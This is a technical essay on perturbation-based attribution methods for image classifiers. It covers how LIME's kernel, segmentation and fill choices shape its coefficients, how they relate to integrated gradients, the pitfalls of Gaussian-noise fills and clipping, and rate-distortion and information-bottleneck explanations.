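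Because the fair coin rarely produces copies with many more or fewer than 30 missing superpixels, the weighting lowers the average only from 30 to about 29.

Suppose the frog rule applies to a photograph with 60 superpixels, 58 of which have no effect. The default settings then give the face about 0.61 and the feet about 0.21, nearly the same as the wide-kernel values of 0.6 and 0.2. With three superpixels, the same kernel gave 0.71 and 0.31. A finer segmentation keeps the share of removed patches closer to one half, so the samples get more similar proximity weights. Lin and colleagues also note that LIME's default settings approach limiting cases in which it reduces to other methods.

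So a coefficient from default image LIME mostly describes what a superpixel adds to a picture that has already lost half its content. This can differ a lot from the superpixel's effect in the intact picture. Covering the frog's face in the intact photograph lowers the score by 0.8, and a user can measure that drop with two queries and no surrogate.

In tabular data, an explanation can also reflect the model's behaviour in other regions of the input space. *Regional Explanations* (2026) tested LIME on a model that does not use one variable for a certain group of inputs. LIME still gave that variable non-zero coefficients for inputs in the group. A user would wrongly conclude that the variable had contributed to those predictions.

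A narrower kernel would favour the intact picture, but under fair-coin sampling it gives almost every copy a negligible weight, as *GLIME* (2023) shows. Lin and colleagues also provide an argument for the broad average, having calculated how far the attributions can move when the model's scores change slightly. If the change in the scores is measured by its Euclidean length over all masks, the Banzhaf value is the least sensitive method in its class and single-patch occlusion the most sensitive. With 60 superpixels, the attributions can move by at most about 7.8 times the change in the scores for occlusion, and about two billionths of it for the Banzhaf value. The score of the intact picture enters every occlusion attribution, whereas the Banzhaf value depends only slightly on the score of any one of the 2⁶⁰ masks.

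The comparison overstates LIME's advantage, though, because a run with 1,000 copies averages over 1,000 masks. Occlusion and the Banzhaf value also have the same bound on the largest shift in any single score. A user who cares about the effect of covering a patch in this picture has no strong reason to give up locality for that robustness.

### A detector for a fixed shape

The simplest model that Garreau and Mardaoui analysed scores a greyscale image 1 if every pixel in a given shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. They filled removed superpixels with black, so removing any superpixel that overlaps the shape makes the score 0.

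If the whole shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and all the others get 0, whatever the kernel width. This is exactly the right answer. If the shape spans $p$ superpixels, the detector fires only when all $p$ are present, which happens in $1/2^p$ of the copies. Given that one of them is present, the proportion is $1/2^{p-1}$. The wide-kernel formula gives each of the $p$ superpixels

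$$2\left(\frac{1}{2^{p-1}}-\frac{1}{2^p}\right)=\frac{1}{2^{p-1}}$$

and gives the rest of the picture zero. A superpixel that contains a single pixel of the shape gets the same coefficient as one that contains nearly all of it.

Garreau and Mardaoui describe this as dividing the importance evenly among the superpixels. The shares are equal, but they add up to 1 only for one or two superpixels. The table gives the coefficients and two quantities that follow from the same fit.

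| Superpixels spanned | Coefficient of each | Sum of coefficients | Surrogate's score for the intact picture | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Only the segmentation differs between rows; the detector and the picture stay the same, and the detector's true score for the intact picture is always 1. A reader therefore cannot tell from a coefficient's size how strongly a model depends on a region without also knowing how finely the segmentation divided that region. For the same reason, it is unsafe to compare coefficients between two pictures, or between two segmentations of one picture.

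With ten superpixels, sampling error may hide the explanation completely. The detector fires in about one in 1,024 altered copies, so a default run contains roughly one such copy besides the original. Each coefficient then has a sampling error of about 0.002, as large as the coefficient itself. This may partly explain why Rashid and colleagues got a nearly uniform explanation for a hyena image they cut into 200 pieces. If a network responds only to several parts of the animal together, few half-erased copies will contain them all.

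The table also shows that the surrogate can be badly wrong about the picture it is meant to explain. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found this error in practice in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*. They compared LIME with their own methods, which force the linear formula to match the model's output at the original input, a requirement they call anchoring. In their classification and regression tests, LIME systematically failed to match that output. It sometimes had a lower average error over the altered inputs, but their measurements indicate that this was because it didn't have to match the output at the original input.

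Koriche and colleagues judged the explanations by relevance error, which measures how far the model's output for the original input differs from its outputs for altered inputs to which the linear formula gives the same value as the original. LIME did consistently worse than the anchored methods. This is a fair criticism of LIME as a summary of one prediction, although Koriche and colleagues designed their methods to reduce relevance error.

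The surrogate's error on the original picture can distinguish two cases with identical coefficients. Suppose that a score is 0.9 when both the face and the feet are visible and 0.1 otherwise. With equal weights, each part gets a coefficient of 0.4, the same as in the earlier example, where either part was enough for a score of 0.9. A user looking at the highlighted patches could not tell the two cases apart. But the surrogate's value for the intact picture is 0.7 if both parts are necessary and 1.1 if either is enough, compared with a true score of 0.9. Covering one patch at a time also distinguishes the cases, since it lowers the score only if both parts are necessary.

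All the reassuring results for the shape detector depend on the black fill. With LIME's default mean-colour fill, a uniformly bright superpixel stays above the brightness threshold even when it is "removed". If every superpixel the shape touches is like this, the detector fires on all 1,000 copies and every coefficient is zero, even though the score depends only on those superpixels.

### A linear model

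The other test model multiplies the value of each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x)=\sum_u \lambda_u x_u$$

In an altered copy, a pixel of superpixel $j$ has its original value $x_u$ if $z_j = 1$ and the fill's value $r_u$ if $z_j = 0$. Substituting this into the model gives

$$f = \sum_u \lambda_u r_u + \sum_j z_j \sum_{u\in j}\lambda_u\,(x_u-r_u)$$

This is a weighted sum of the mask entries, so the surrogate can reproduce it exactly. The coefficient of superpixel $j$ is the inner sum, which multiplies each weight by the difference between pixel and fill and adds the results over the superpixel. The constant is the model's score for a picture made entirely of fill. Adding all the coefficients to this constant gives the exact score of the original picture, so for linear models the surrogate passes Koriche and colleagues' anchoring test.

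In this formula, a superpixel's coefficient depends on the fill. Suppose a superpixel has 100 pixels, each with a brightness of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a weight of 0.01. A black fill gives it a coefficient of 100 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9, mid-grey (0.5) gives 0.4, and white gives −0.1. The superpixel's mean colour gives exactly zero, because the patch is uniform and the fill is identical to it. The model's weights are the same in every case, so "this patch raises the score" always means "this patch gives a higher score than the fill would".

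Garreau and Mardaoui demonstrated the zero coefficient with a handwritten digit. They gave the linear model weights that grow towards the lower right corner, where one superpixel was entirely black. That superpixel got a coefficient of zero with a black fill, although it contained some of the largest weights. Garreau and Mardaoui's slides from a 2022 talk show the same weakness in a deep network, using a picture that InceptionV3 labelled "Band Aid" with 25.4% probability.

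When the model being explained is linear, a superpixel's coefficient under the default mean-colour fill depends only on whether the larger weights fall on the brighter or the darker pixels within the patch. It contains no information about the patch's overall colour. If the model gives all the pixels equal weight, their differences from the mean cancel out and the coefficient is zero, whatever the patch looks like. If a network recognises a lime by a large expanse of green, the coefficients could therefore greatly understate the importance of the green. They would understate the importance of texture less in a network that responds to it.

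The linear result does not depend on the kernel width, because each superpixel adds the same amount to the score whichever others are present. Averages over lightly cut and heavily cut copies therefore agree. If a coefficient changes with the kernel width by more than it varies between runs, as one did in the 2022 slides, the superpixels interact, and no single number can express the effect of that superpixel.

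### The link to integrated gradients

Deep networks are not linear, but one can approximate a network with a linear model and apply the formula to that model. Saturation often makes the gradient at the original picture a poor basis for the approximation, though it is the obvious choice. Suppose a score depends only on the brightness x of one pixel, and equals 2x up to x = 0.5 and 1 above that. At x = 1 the gradient is zero, even though the pixel's brightness is the only reason the score is high.

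Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids this problem by averaging. The method starts from a baseline $x'$, which *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes as an uninformative input, such as a black image, with a score near zero. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the picture $x$, computes the gradient along the way, and gives pixel $u$ the attribution

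$$\mathrm{IG}_u=(x_u-x'_u)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_u}\,dt$$

In the one-pixel example, with black as the baseline, the gradient is 2 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. Its average is 1, so the pixel's attribution is 1, which is the whole score. In general, the attributions add up to the picture's score minus the baseline's, a property called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) traces the formula to the Aumann–Shapley method, which economists developed for dividing a joint cost.

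Garreau and Mardaoui replaced the weights $\lambda_u$ in their linear formula with the averaged gradients, using LIME's fill as the baseline. The predicted coefficient of a superpixel is then the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels. They compared this prediction with actual LIME explanations for 1,000 small CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 larger ImageNet photographs. For each image, they compared the two lists of superpixels with the highest coefficients using the Jaccard index, which is the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

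| Network | Images | Layers | Overlap of top 5 | Overlap of top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG-like, small | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| VGG-like, medium | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| VGG-like, large | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 88 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 121 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 159 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

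An index of 0.35 means that the two lists of five share two or three superpixels. Two random lists of five from 60 would score 0.05, so even for InceptionV3 the agreement is well above chance. For lists of ten, Garreau and Mardaoui give the chance level as 0.06, but it is closer to 0.09, so the 0.36 is about four times chance. They suggest that the link weakens as models become more complex. Part of the drop between the two sets of images may instead come from the number of superpixels. The CIFAR-10 pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and lists drawn from fewer superpixels overlap more by chance. With 15 superpixels, two random lists of five would already score about 0.21. Within CIFAR-10, however, the overlap also falls steadily as layers are added, which supports their suggestion.

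*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* treats LIME and integrated gradients as ways of approximating a model near an input, but they query the model on quite different images. The paper's account of integrated gradients uses copies of the whole input dimmed by a random factor, whereas LIME's copies keep some patches at full strength and remove others.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) adds that LIME's surrogate is not strictly an approximation of the model, because the surrogate takes a mask as input and the model takes pixels.

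If all the superpixels fade in together from the fill, and the score follows the frog rule with the fraction $t$ in place of each mask entry, integrated gradients gives the face the average of $0.4 + 0.4t$ over the path, which is 0.6. The feet get the average of $0.4t$, which is 0.2. Both values match LIME's wide-kernel coefficients. But if a score requires three superpixels at once, integrated gradients gives each of them 1/3 and LIME gives each 1/4. With ten superpixels, the values are 0.1 and 0.002.

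Such differences can also change the ranking. In the rule $f = 0.17z_1 + 0.6z_2z_3z_4$, LIME with a wide kernel gives the first superpixel 0.17 and the other three 0.15 each, so the first ranks highest. Integrated gradients gives the first 0.17 and the other three 0.2 each, so the first ranks last. A network that combines many parts of a picture will contain many such products, which fits Garreau and Mardaoui's observation that the coefficients differed considerably even where the top superpixels overlapped.

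Using the mean-colour fill as the baseline makes the baseline a coarse mosaic of the original picture, which a network may still recognise. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the two images' scores, so if the picture scores 0.9 and the mosaic 0.8, the attributions sum to only 0.1.

The approximation takes little computation if the gradients are available. Garreau and Mardaoui used 20 gradient computations for each image, compared with LIME's 1,000 queries. They did not test whether the resulting explanations are good, and the approximation fails completely for some models. A random forest's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and integrated gradients gives every pixel zero, while LIME can still measure how the output changes when a patch is removed.

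## Filling removed regions with Gaussian noise

With a linear model, a patch's coefficient compares the patch with whatever replaced it, so black, grey and white fills lead to different explanations. Gaussian noise looks like a way to avoid choosing a colour. Fong and Vedaldi list it as one of three ways to delete a region. Their mask $m(u)$ can take any value between 0 and 1, which allows partial deletion, and the first two fills are

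$$\tilde{x}(u)=\begin{cases} m(u)\,x(u)+(1-m(u))\,\mu_0 & \text{constant}\\ m(u)\,x(u)+(1-m(u))\,\eta(u) & \text{noise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mu_0$ is an average colour, and each $\eta(u)$ is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The third fill is Gaussian blur. The published formula for blur multiplies the width of the Gaussian kernel by $m(u)$, which would blur the pixels that the mask keeps. The factor should presumably be $1-m(u)$. Ideally, a deletion would resemble something that could happen to a real photograph. Fong and Vedaldi use the three fills as substitutes because they have no access to the process that produced the picture.

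*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) proposes that a fill should remove information without adding structure of its own, preserve the statistics of the image, and keep the result close to real pictures. It considers four fills, which are uniformly random colours, random colours from a distribution that imitates the colour statistics of photographs, a constant, and blur. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) still found no systematic pattern in how researchers choose a fill.

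### The case for noise

The first of four main arguments for noise is that it favours no colour, which is true of single pixels but not of larger areas. If the noise has a mean of 0.5 and a σ of 0.2 on a scale from black (0) to white (1), the average over a block of 7 by 7 pixels has a standard deviation of 0.2/7, or about 0.03. Any part of a network that responds to average brightness therefore receives nearly the same mid-grey input as it would from a grey fill.

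Noise also destroys local structure, because neighbouring pixels are no longer related. Blur destroys less of it. In *Hide and Seek*, which hides a concept such as a smile and measures the change in a model's output, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) point out that a blurred region mostly keeps its average colour. A constant fill removes both colour and structure, but they object that it leaves a perfectly flat patch, whereas even a plain wall has some grain in a photograph.

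A noise fill is usually much grainier than a wall, though. With σ = 0.2, the difference between two neighbouring pixels has a standard deviation of $0.2\sqrt{2}\approx 0.28$, more than a quarter of the range from black to white. A filter that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour outputs zero everywhere inside a constant patch but responds throughout a noisy one, so the noise that removed the edges of the frog's face also added thousands of new ones.

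The third argument concerns averages. Covert and colleagues argue that only one way of removing features agrees with the standard axioms of probability, which is to average the model's output over the values that the hidden features might have, given the visible ones:

$$F(x_S)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\,]$$

where $S$ is the set of visible features. Averaging over many draws of noise has the same form, but the draws come from the wrong distribution. If a picture shows a frog's body and hides its head, the plausible contents of the gap are frogs' heads at various angles, perhaps with a leaf in front. Independent noise will practically never produce one of these. For a table of measurements that are unrelated to each other and roughly bell-shaped, Gaussian draws with the right mean and variance would be close to the correct distribution. Pixels are very far from that case, and *Information-Theoretic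 Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) gives an example in which noise on the background lowered a bird's score more than noise on the bird.

The last argument for Gaussian noise is that it is mathematically convenient. A normal distribution is fully described by its mean and variance, and simple formulas approximate both after each layer of a network. One can therefore estimate the average effect of all possible noise fills without sampling any. This makes the computation easier, but it does not make the filled images more realistic.

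### Why Fong and Vedaldi preferred blur

Fong and Vedaldi do not use random masks. Their "deletion game" looks for the smallest deletion that makes the score collapse, by minimising

$$\lambda\,\lVert \mathbf{1}-m\rVert_1+f_c(\tilde{x})$$

where the first term charges for each deleted pixel and $f_c$ is the score for the class. A search like this can find masks that exploit quirks of the network. In one example, the mask should have deleted a pole and instead drew sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. In another, it added swirls along the rim of a cup. According to Fong and Vedaldi, noise and constant fills produce such artefacts more easily than blur, because they allow sharp colour contrasts. They used blur by default, with a kernel of up to 10 pixels' standard deviation.

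If the fill is a single noise image that stays fixed throughout the search, the mask can keep each pixel's original value or replace it with a random one that is sometimes much brighter or darker. The search can therefore produce almost any pattern. Blurring allows much less contrast because a blurred pixel usually has a value close to the original. Drawing new noise at every step would also limit the problem, since no particular pixel would be reliably bright.

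There is little evidence against noise in particular. The marks in the sky came from a constant fill, and the swirls came from a mask that had to work with all three fills together. Fong and Vedaldi also discouraged artefacts by shifting the mask by a few random pixels during the search, penalising abrupt changes within it, and enlarging it from a 28 by 28 grid. The danger is even smaller in LIME, because it draws its masks at random and can only switch whole superpixels on or off. Fifty superpixels are too few to form fine swirls. However, the border between a noisy superpixel and its neighbours is still a sharp edge that was not in the photograph.

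*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) reports that blurring can also fail, because some trained agents confused the blurred spot with the target they were looking for. The paper instead filled the spot with the corresponding part of an average image, computed over many frames from the agents' camera. This works well when every frame shows roughly the same scene, but the average of a more varied collection, such as holiday photographs, would be close to a brownish blur.

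### Mean, scale and clipping

The formula doesn't specify the mean or standard deviation of the noise. A sensible starting point is to estimate both from the training images, separately for each colour channel. Tokas and colleagues give the usual ImageNet average as (124, 116, 104) on a scale from 0 to 255, so noise with the same mean in all three channels would look slightly tinted by comparison. Satellite images need more care because their pixel values have no fixed scale. For images with four spectral bands, Tokas and colleagues based the standard deviation of the noise on each band's range of values.

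A normal distribution has no upper or lower limit, but pixel values do. Programs therefore clip the noise by setting values below the minimum to the minimum and values above the maximum to the maximum. Without clipping, out-of-range values can wrap around when stored as unsigned integers. In 8 bits, for example, a noise value of −5 would become 251, turning a pixel that should be black almost white. Tokas and colleagues clip before saving to prevent this.

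Clipping also changes the distribution of the noise. If a dark channel has a mean of 0.2 and the noise has a σ of 0.3, about a quarter of the draws are negative and become 0, which raises the average of the fill from 0.2 to about 0.245. Choosing σ so that the mean lies at least two standard deviations from either limit keeps this shift very small.

A more extreme case is one of the seven fills in *Hide and Seek*, which uses noise with mean 0, clipped to the range from 0 to 255. If the value of 20 that Tokas and colleagues give is the standard deviation, half of the resulting values are exactly 0 and the average is about 8. The fill is therefore nearly black with faint speckles, and results obtained with it are weak evidence about noise around a neutral grey. Another of their fills blurs this noise with a kernel of 20 pixels to make it smoother and more like a photograph. A blur this wide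 averages over thousands of pixels. By the usual formula, the remaining variation is about 0.2 of one brightness level, which disappears when the program rounds to whole numbers. The fill becomes a flat, nearly black patch, although the noise was meant to avoid flat patches.

For each image, Tokas and colleagues try all seven fills and keep the one that best removes the concept according to a separate vision-language model, a network that relates pictures to text. This is a reasonable way to check that a smile has gone. But the attribution for one photograph may come from a black fill and the attribution for the next from blur, and their overall score for a concept averages attributions made with different fills.

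Clipping can even replace the intended operation with a different one. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) tested which parts of small CIFAR-10 images their networks relied on. They moved a 5-by-5-pixel window across each image, added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 inside it, clipped the values to between 0 and 1, and recorded the drop in the probability of the correct class. This additive noise should have left most of the image visible.

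However, the pixels were already normalised, with each channel's mean subtracted and the result rescaled. A value of 0 therefore stood for the average colour, and everything darker was negative. After clipping, a dark pixel at −1.5 becomes 0, a moderately bright one at 0.5 stays close to 0.5, and a very bright one at 1.8 becomes 1. Butkus and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the clipping has the main effect and sets darker-than-average pixels to the mean colour, so they call the operation a partial occlusion. The noise itself has little effect, since a σ of 0.05 is only about three of the 255 brightness levels if the rescaling divided by about a quarter of the brightness range.

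The resulting attributions depend on brightness in a way unrelated to the network. A patch with all its values between 0 and 1 barely changes, so it gets an attribution near zero however important it is. Butkus and colleagues used the maps mainly to compare networks, and concluded that those under strong pressure to use few layers drew on features spread across the image. They treated all the networks the same way, so the error affects this comparison less than it would affect the interpretation of any single map. Clipping instead at the normalised values of black and white easily avoids the mistake. With a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25, those are −1.8 and 2.2.

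### One noise image or fresh noise for each copy

A program can draw one noise image and use it for every altered copy, or draw new noise each time. A linear model $f(x)=\sum_u\lambda_u x_u$ shows the difference exactly. With a fixed noise image $\eta$, the noise plays the same part as any other fixed fill, so the coefficient of superpixel $j$ is

$$\beta_j=\sum_{u\in j}\lambda_u\,(x_u-\eta(u))$$

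Another noise image would give another coefficient. If the noise has mean $\mu$, the coefficients from different noise images average $\sum_{u\in j}\lambda_u(x_u-\mu)$, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\Lambda_j},\qquad \Lambda_j=\sum_{u\in j}\lambda_u^2$$

More copies do not reduce this spread, because all of them contain the same noise.

With fresh noise, the score of a copy is the score it would have with a constant fill of colour $\mu$, plus a random error from the removed pixels. The errors average zero, so the expected coefficient is again

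$$\mathbb{E}[\beta_j]=\sum_{u\in j}\lambda_u\,(x_u-\mu)$$

For a linear model, then, fresh noise has the same expected explanation as a plain fill with the mean of the noise, and σ has no effect on it. What σ adds is variance. If superpixel $j$ is present in half of $n$ equally weighted copies, its coefficient is roughly the difference between the mean scores of the two halves. The noise gives this difference a standard deviation of about

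$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\Lambda}{n}}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the sum of $\lambda_u^2$ over the whole picture. This spread does shrink as the number of copies grows. If the $d$ superpixels have similar weights, $\Lambda=d\Lambda_j$, and fresh noise gives the more precise answer as soon as $n$ is greater than $2d$. LIME's default of 1,000 copies easily meets that condition for most segmentations.

The table applies the formulas to a picture with 50 superpixels of 100 pixels each. All pixels have a brightness of 0.9, the noise has mean 0.5 and σ = 0.2 (ignoring clipping), and there are 1,000 copies.

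| Weights of the pixels in each superpixel | Expected coefficient | Spread with one fixed noise image | Spread with fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Alternating 0.1 and −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

In the first row, either choice is good enough. The second row describes a model that responds to fine texture, and the picture has none, so every coefficient should be 0. One fixed noise image would typically give the superpixels coefficients of around 0.2 or −0.2 by chance. The fit would also have an R² of exactly 1, because with a fixed fill the score is an exact weighted sum of the mask entries. With fresh noise, the chance values are smaller and R² is close to 0, so the user can tell that the coefficients explain almost nothing.

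Real networks contain many texture filters, so drawing fresh noise for each query is the better default. For a given number of queries, drawing a new mask with each noise fill is also better than trying several fills on one mask. Both reduce the error from the noise equally, but new masks also reduce the error from sampling too few combinations of regions. The LIME library has no noise fill, so users have to write their own.

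### Zero-mean noise is not a zero fill

The equivalence between fresh noise and a constant fill ends as soon as the model has a single non-linear unit. The most common one, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. With a zero fill its output is zero. With noise of mean 0 and standard deviation σ, half of the draws are negative and give zero, but the positive half has nothing to cancel it. The mean output is

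$$\int_0^\infty z\,\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-z^2/2\sigma^2}\,dz=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.4\,\sigma$$

Suppose the whole model is one ReLU applied to one pixel with the normalised value 1. Replacing the pixel with zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so its attribution is 1. With noise, the attribution is $1-0.4\sigma$, which is 0.6 for σ = 1 and 0.2 for σ = 2. For σ = 3 it is −0.2, and a user would conclude that the pixel lowers the score. The model, the pixel and the mean of the fill are the same in each case.

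A unit in a real network adds up many inputs before applying the ReLU. If a filter weights each of 147 pixel values by 0.1 or −0.1, independent noise with σ = 1 gives the sum a standard deviation of $\sqrt{147\times 0.01}\approx 1.2$, and the mean output of the ReLU is about 0.48. The next layer then receives a steady signal from a region that is supposed to be missing.

For an input with mean $\mu$, the mean output is

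$$\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)+\mu\,F(\mu/\sigma)$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $F$ its cumulative distribution function. If $\mu$ is two standard deviations above zero, the result is within half a per cent of $\mu$, so the noise makes almost no difference to the average. Two standard deviations below zero, the mean output is under 0.01σ. The effect is therefore largest in units whose average input lies close to the point where they switch on.

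### Rate-distortion explanation

The formula for the mean output is one step in a method that uses Gaussian noise without drawing any samples. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, look for the smallest part of an input that is enough to preserve the score. They keep the features in a set $S$, fill the rest with random values to get an altered input $y$, and define the distortion as

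$$D(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\bigl(f(x)-f(y)\bigr)^2\right]$$

The rate-distortion function, a term from the theory of data compression, gives the size of the smallest set whose distortion does not exceed a limit $\epsilon$:

$$R(\epsilon)=\min\{\,|S| : D(S)\le\epsilon\,\}$$

In the frog example, the score is 0.9 with face and feet, 0.5 with the face alone and 0.1 without the face. Keeping both parts gives zero distortion, keeping only the face gives ½ × 0.4² = 0.08, and keeping nothing gives ½ × 0.8² = 0.32. The explanation is therefore "face and feet" for a distortion limit below 0.08, and "face" for a limit from 0.08 up to 0.32.

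Finding the smallest set of regions sufficient for a high score is a different task from LIME's. If either the face or the feet alone is enough for a high score, LIME gives both the same coefficient, but the smallest sufficient set contains only one of them, and the definition doesn't determine which. The other counts as non-relevant, even though the network would have relied on it if the first had been hidden.

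Finding the smallest set is extremely hard in general. Macdonald and colleagues studied yes-or-no classifiers whose inputs are zeros and ones, with each hidden value equally likely to be 0 or 1. They showed that deciding whether some set of a given size preserves the answer with a given probability (at least one half and less than one) is complete for the class NP^PP. Such problems combine a search over many sets with a hard probability calculation for each one, and computer scientists assume that the class is significantly harder than NP. Even approximating the smallest set is hard. Keeping all $d$ features always works and gives a set at most $d$ times as large as the smallest. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which is hardly better than keeping everything. Assuming P ≠ NP, these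 worst-case results rule out a fast method that finds the smallest set for every network, but they were proved with specially constructed circuits and don't show that the problem is hard for a typical photograph.

Macdonald and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no choice with a relevance $s_i$ between 0 and 1 for each feature. The altered input mixes signal and noise,

$$y=s\odot x+(1-s)\odot n$$

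where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. This is the same mixture as Fong and Vedaldi's noise fill. The method, Rate-Distortion Explanation or RDE, then minimises

$$D(s)+\lambda\sum_i s_i,\qquad D(s)=\tfrac12\bigl(f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(y)]\bigr)^2+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}[f(y)]$$

The distortion depends only on the mean and the variance of the score, and these are what RDE computes by passing Gaussian moments through the network:

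1. At the input, feature $i$ has mean $s_ix_i+(1-s_i)\mu_i$ and standard deviation $(1-s_i)\sigma_i$.
2. A linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ turns a mean $\mu$ into $W\mu+b$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ into $W\Sigma W^\top$, which is exact.
3. A ReLU changes the mean according to the formula above, and a similar formula gives the variance. The output is no longer normally distributed, but the method treats it as if it were, with the same mean and variance.
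4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the last layer gives the mean and variance of the score.

The result is an explicit formula, so gradient descent can adjust $s$ without sampling error, but the approximations accumulate. The simplest version ignores correlations between units, even though neighbouring filters share many of their pixels. If two units always had the same output, their average would have the same variance as each unit, but this version would compute half that variance. A second version tracks the strongest correlations with a low-rank matrix.

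A relevance score is meaningful only together with the penalty λ used to compute it. For a model that is a single ReLU on one pixel with value 1, and noise with mean 0 and σ = 1, the distortion is about 0.35 at $s=0$, 0.20 at $s=0.5$ and 0 at $s=1$. With λ = 0.5, the optimal value is $s=0$, so the only pixel in the model is treated as irrelevant. With λ = 0.05, the optimal value is about $s=0.98$. Macdonald and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for one dataset and 0.05 for the other, after tuning the settings on one image from each.

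RDE was tested on handwritten digits (MNIST) with a small convolutional network, and on colour photographs (STL-10) with VGG-16. The noise had either the mean and variance of the training images or a low-rank covariance estimated from them. The low-rank covariance correlates the pixels, which gives the noise some of the smoothness of real pictures. For one "6", RDE highlighted an area at the top that distinguishes a 6 from a 0 or an 8. For a photograph of a dog, the low-rank version picked out finer details in the face.

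To compare methods, Macdonald and colleagues started from a random input, restored the original pixels in order of relevance, and measured how quickly the distortion (the difference between the score and its original value) fell. They used 50 images from each dataset, with 512 random inputs per digit and 64 per photograph. On the digits, distortion fell fastest for RDE, ahead of LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and four other methods. On the photographs, RDE's distortion fell fastest only while few pixels were restored, and it did not stay lowest. Macdonald and colleagues expected this because RDE looks for small sets of pixels.

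This test favours RDE because it measures nearly the same quantity that RDE minimises. Estimating the noise from the training data can also make the method miss relevant regions. The corners of MNIST images are black in practically every picture, so the noise there has a mean of black and almost no variance. Filling a black corner with this noise changes almost nothing, so the corner cannot count as relevant even if the network would react strongly to a mark in it. The calculation also requires the weights of every layer, so it cannot be used when the model is accessible only through queries.

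### Information-bottleneck attribution

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, also mix signal with noise, but they do it in a hidden layer. Their method cuts the network at a layer whose outputs, or features, still correspond to locations in the picture. If $R$ is a feature's normal value, the next layer receives

$$Z=\lambda R+(1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_R,\sigma_R^2)$$

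Here $\lambda$ is a mask value between 0 and 1, unrelated to the penalty in RDE. The feature passes unchanged at $\lambda=1$ and is replaced entirely by noise at $\lambda=0$. Schulz and colleagues measure the mean $\mu_R$ and variance $\sigma_R^2$ of each feature on real images and match the noise to them, so a feature replaced by noise keeps its usual range. This avoids the steady false signal that noisy pixels can send through the first layers. However, the noise is independent for each feature, while real features vary together, so the later layers may still receive combinations that no photograph produces.

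The method charges for information instead of counting features. The price of a feature is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, between $Z$ for this picture and pure noise. For normal distributions it works out as

$$\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left[-\ln(1-\lambda)+\frac{(1-\lambda)^2+\lambda^2 r^2-1}{2}\right]\ \text{bits},\qquad r=\frac{R-\mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

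This penalty is zero at $\lambda=0$. At $\lambda=0.5$, it is 0.46 bits for a feature at its average value and 1.18 bits for one two standard deviations away, because an unusual value carries more information to the next layer. The penalty grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches 1, whereas in RDE a fully preserved feature adds no more than the fixed penalty.

Schulz and colleagues then search for the mask that minimises the classification error for the target class plus $\beta$ times the total information. The mask starts at $\lambda\approx 0.993$, which leaves the network almost undisturbed. The search has ten steps, and each step runs the network on ten copies of the picture with fresh noise. One explanation therefore takes 100 runs, compared with LIME's 1,000, but each run also requires a gradient. They add up the information at each location and enlarge the result to the size of the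 picture, which gives a heat map in bits. In a photograph of monkeys, the faces had up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree had close to zero.

The total is an upper bound on the information that passes, so a score of zero means that the network can do without the information from that area. But Schulz and colleagues note that the network might still use the area when there is no noise. If a picture shows two monkeys, the search may delete one because the other is enough for the label. A location in the hidden layer also depends on more of the picture than the small square it occupies in the heat map. In ResNet-50, the layer they chose has one location for every 8 by 8 pixels, but the sizes of the preceding filters imply that each location draws on a square about 90 pixels wide. A low score for a square therefore does not prove that its pixels are unnecessary, because their information may pass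 through neighbouring locations.

The search also tends to raise the score. Afterwards, the network usually gave the target class a probability close to 1, which Schulz and colleagues take as a sign that the noise removed only evidence against that class. The heat map therefore shows what is sufficient for a confident prediction, but it doesn't explain why an original score was only 0.6.
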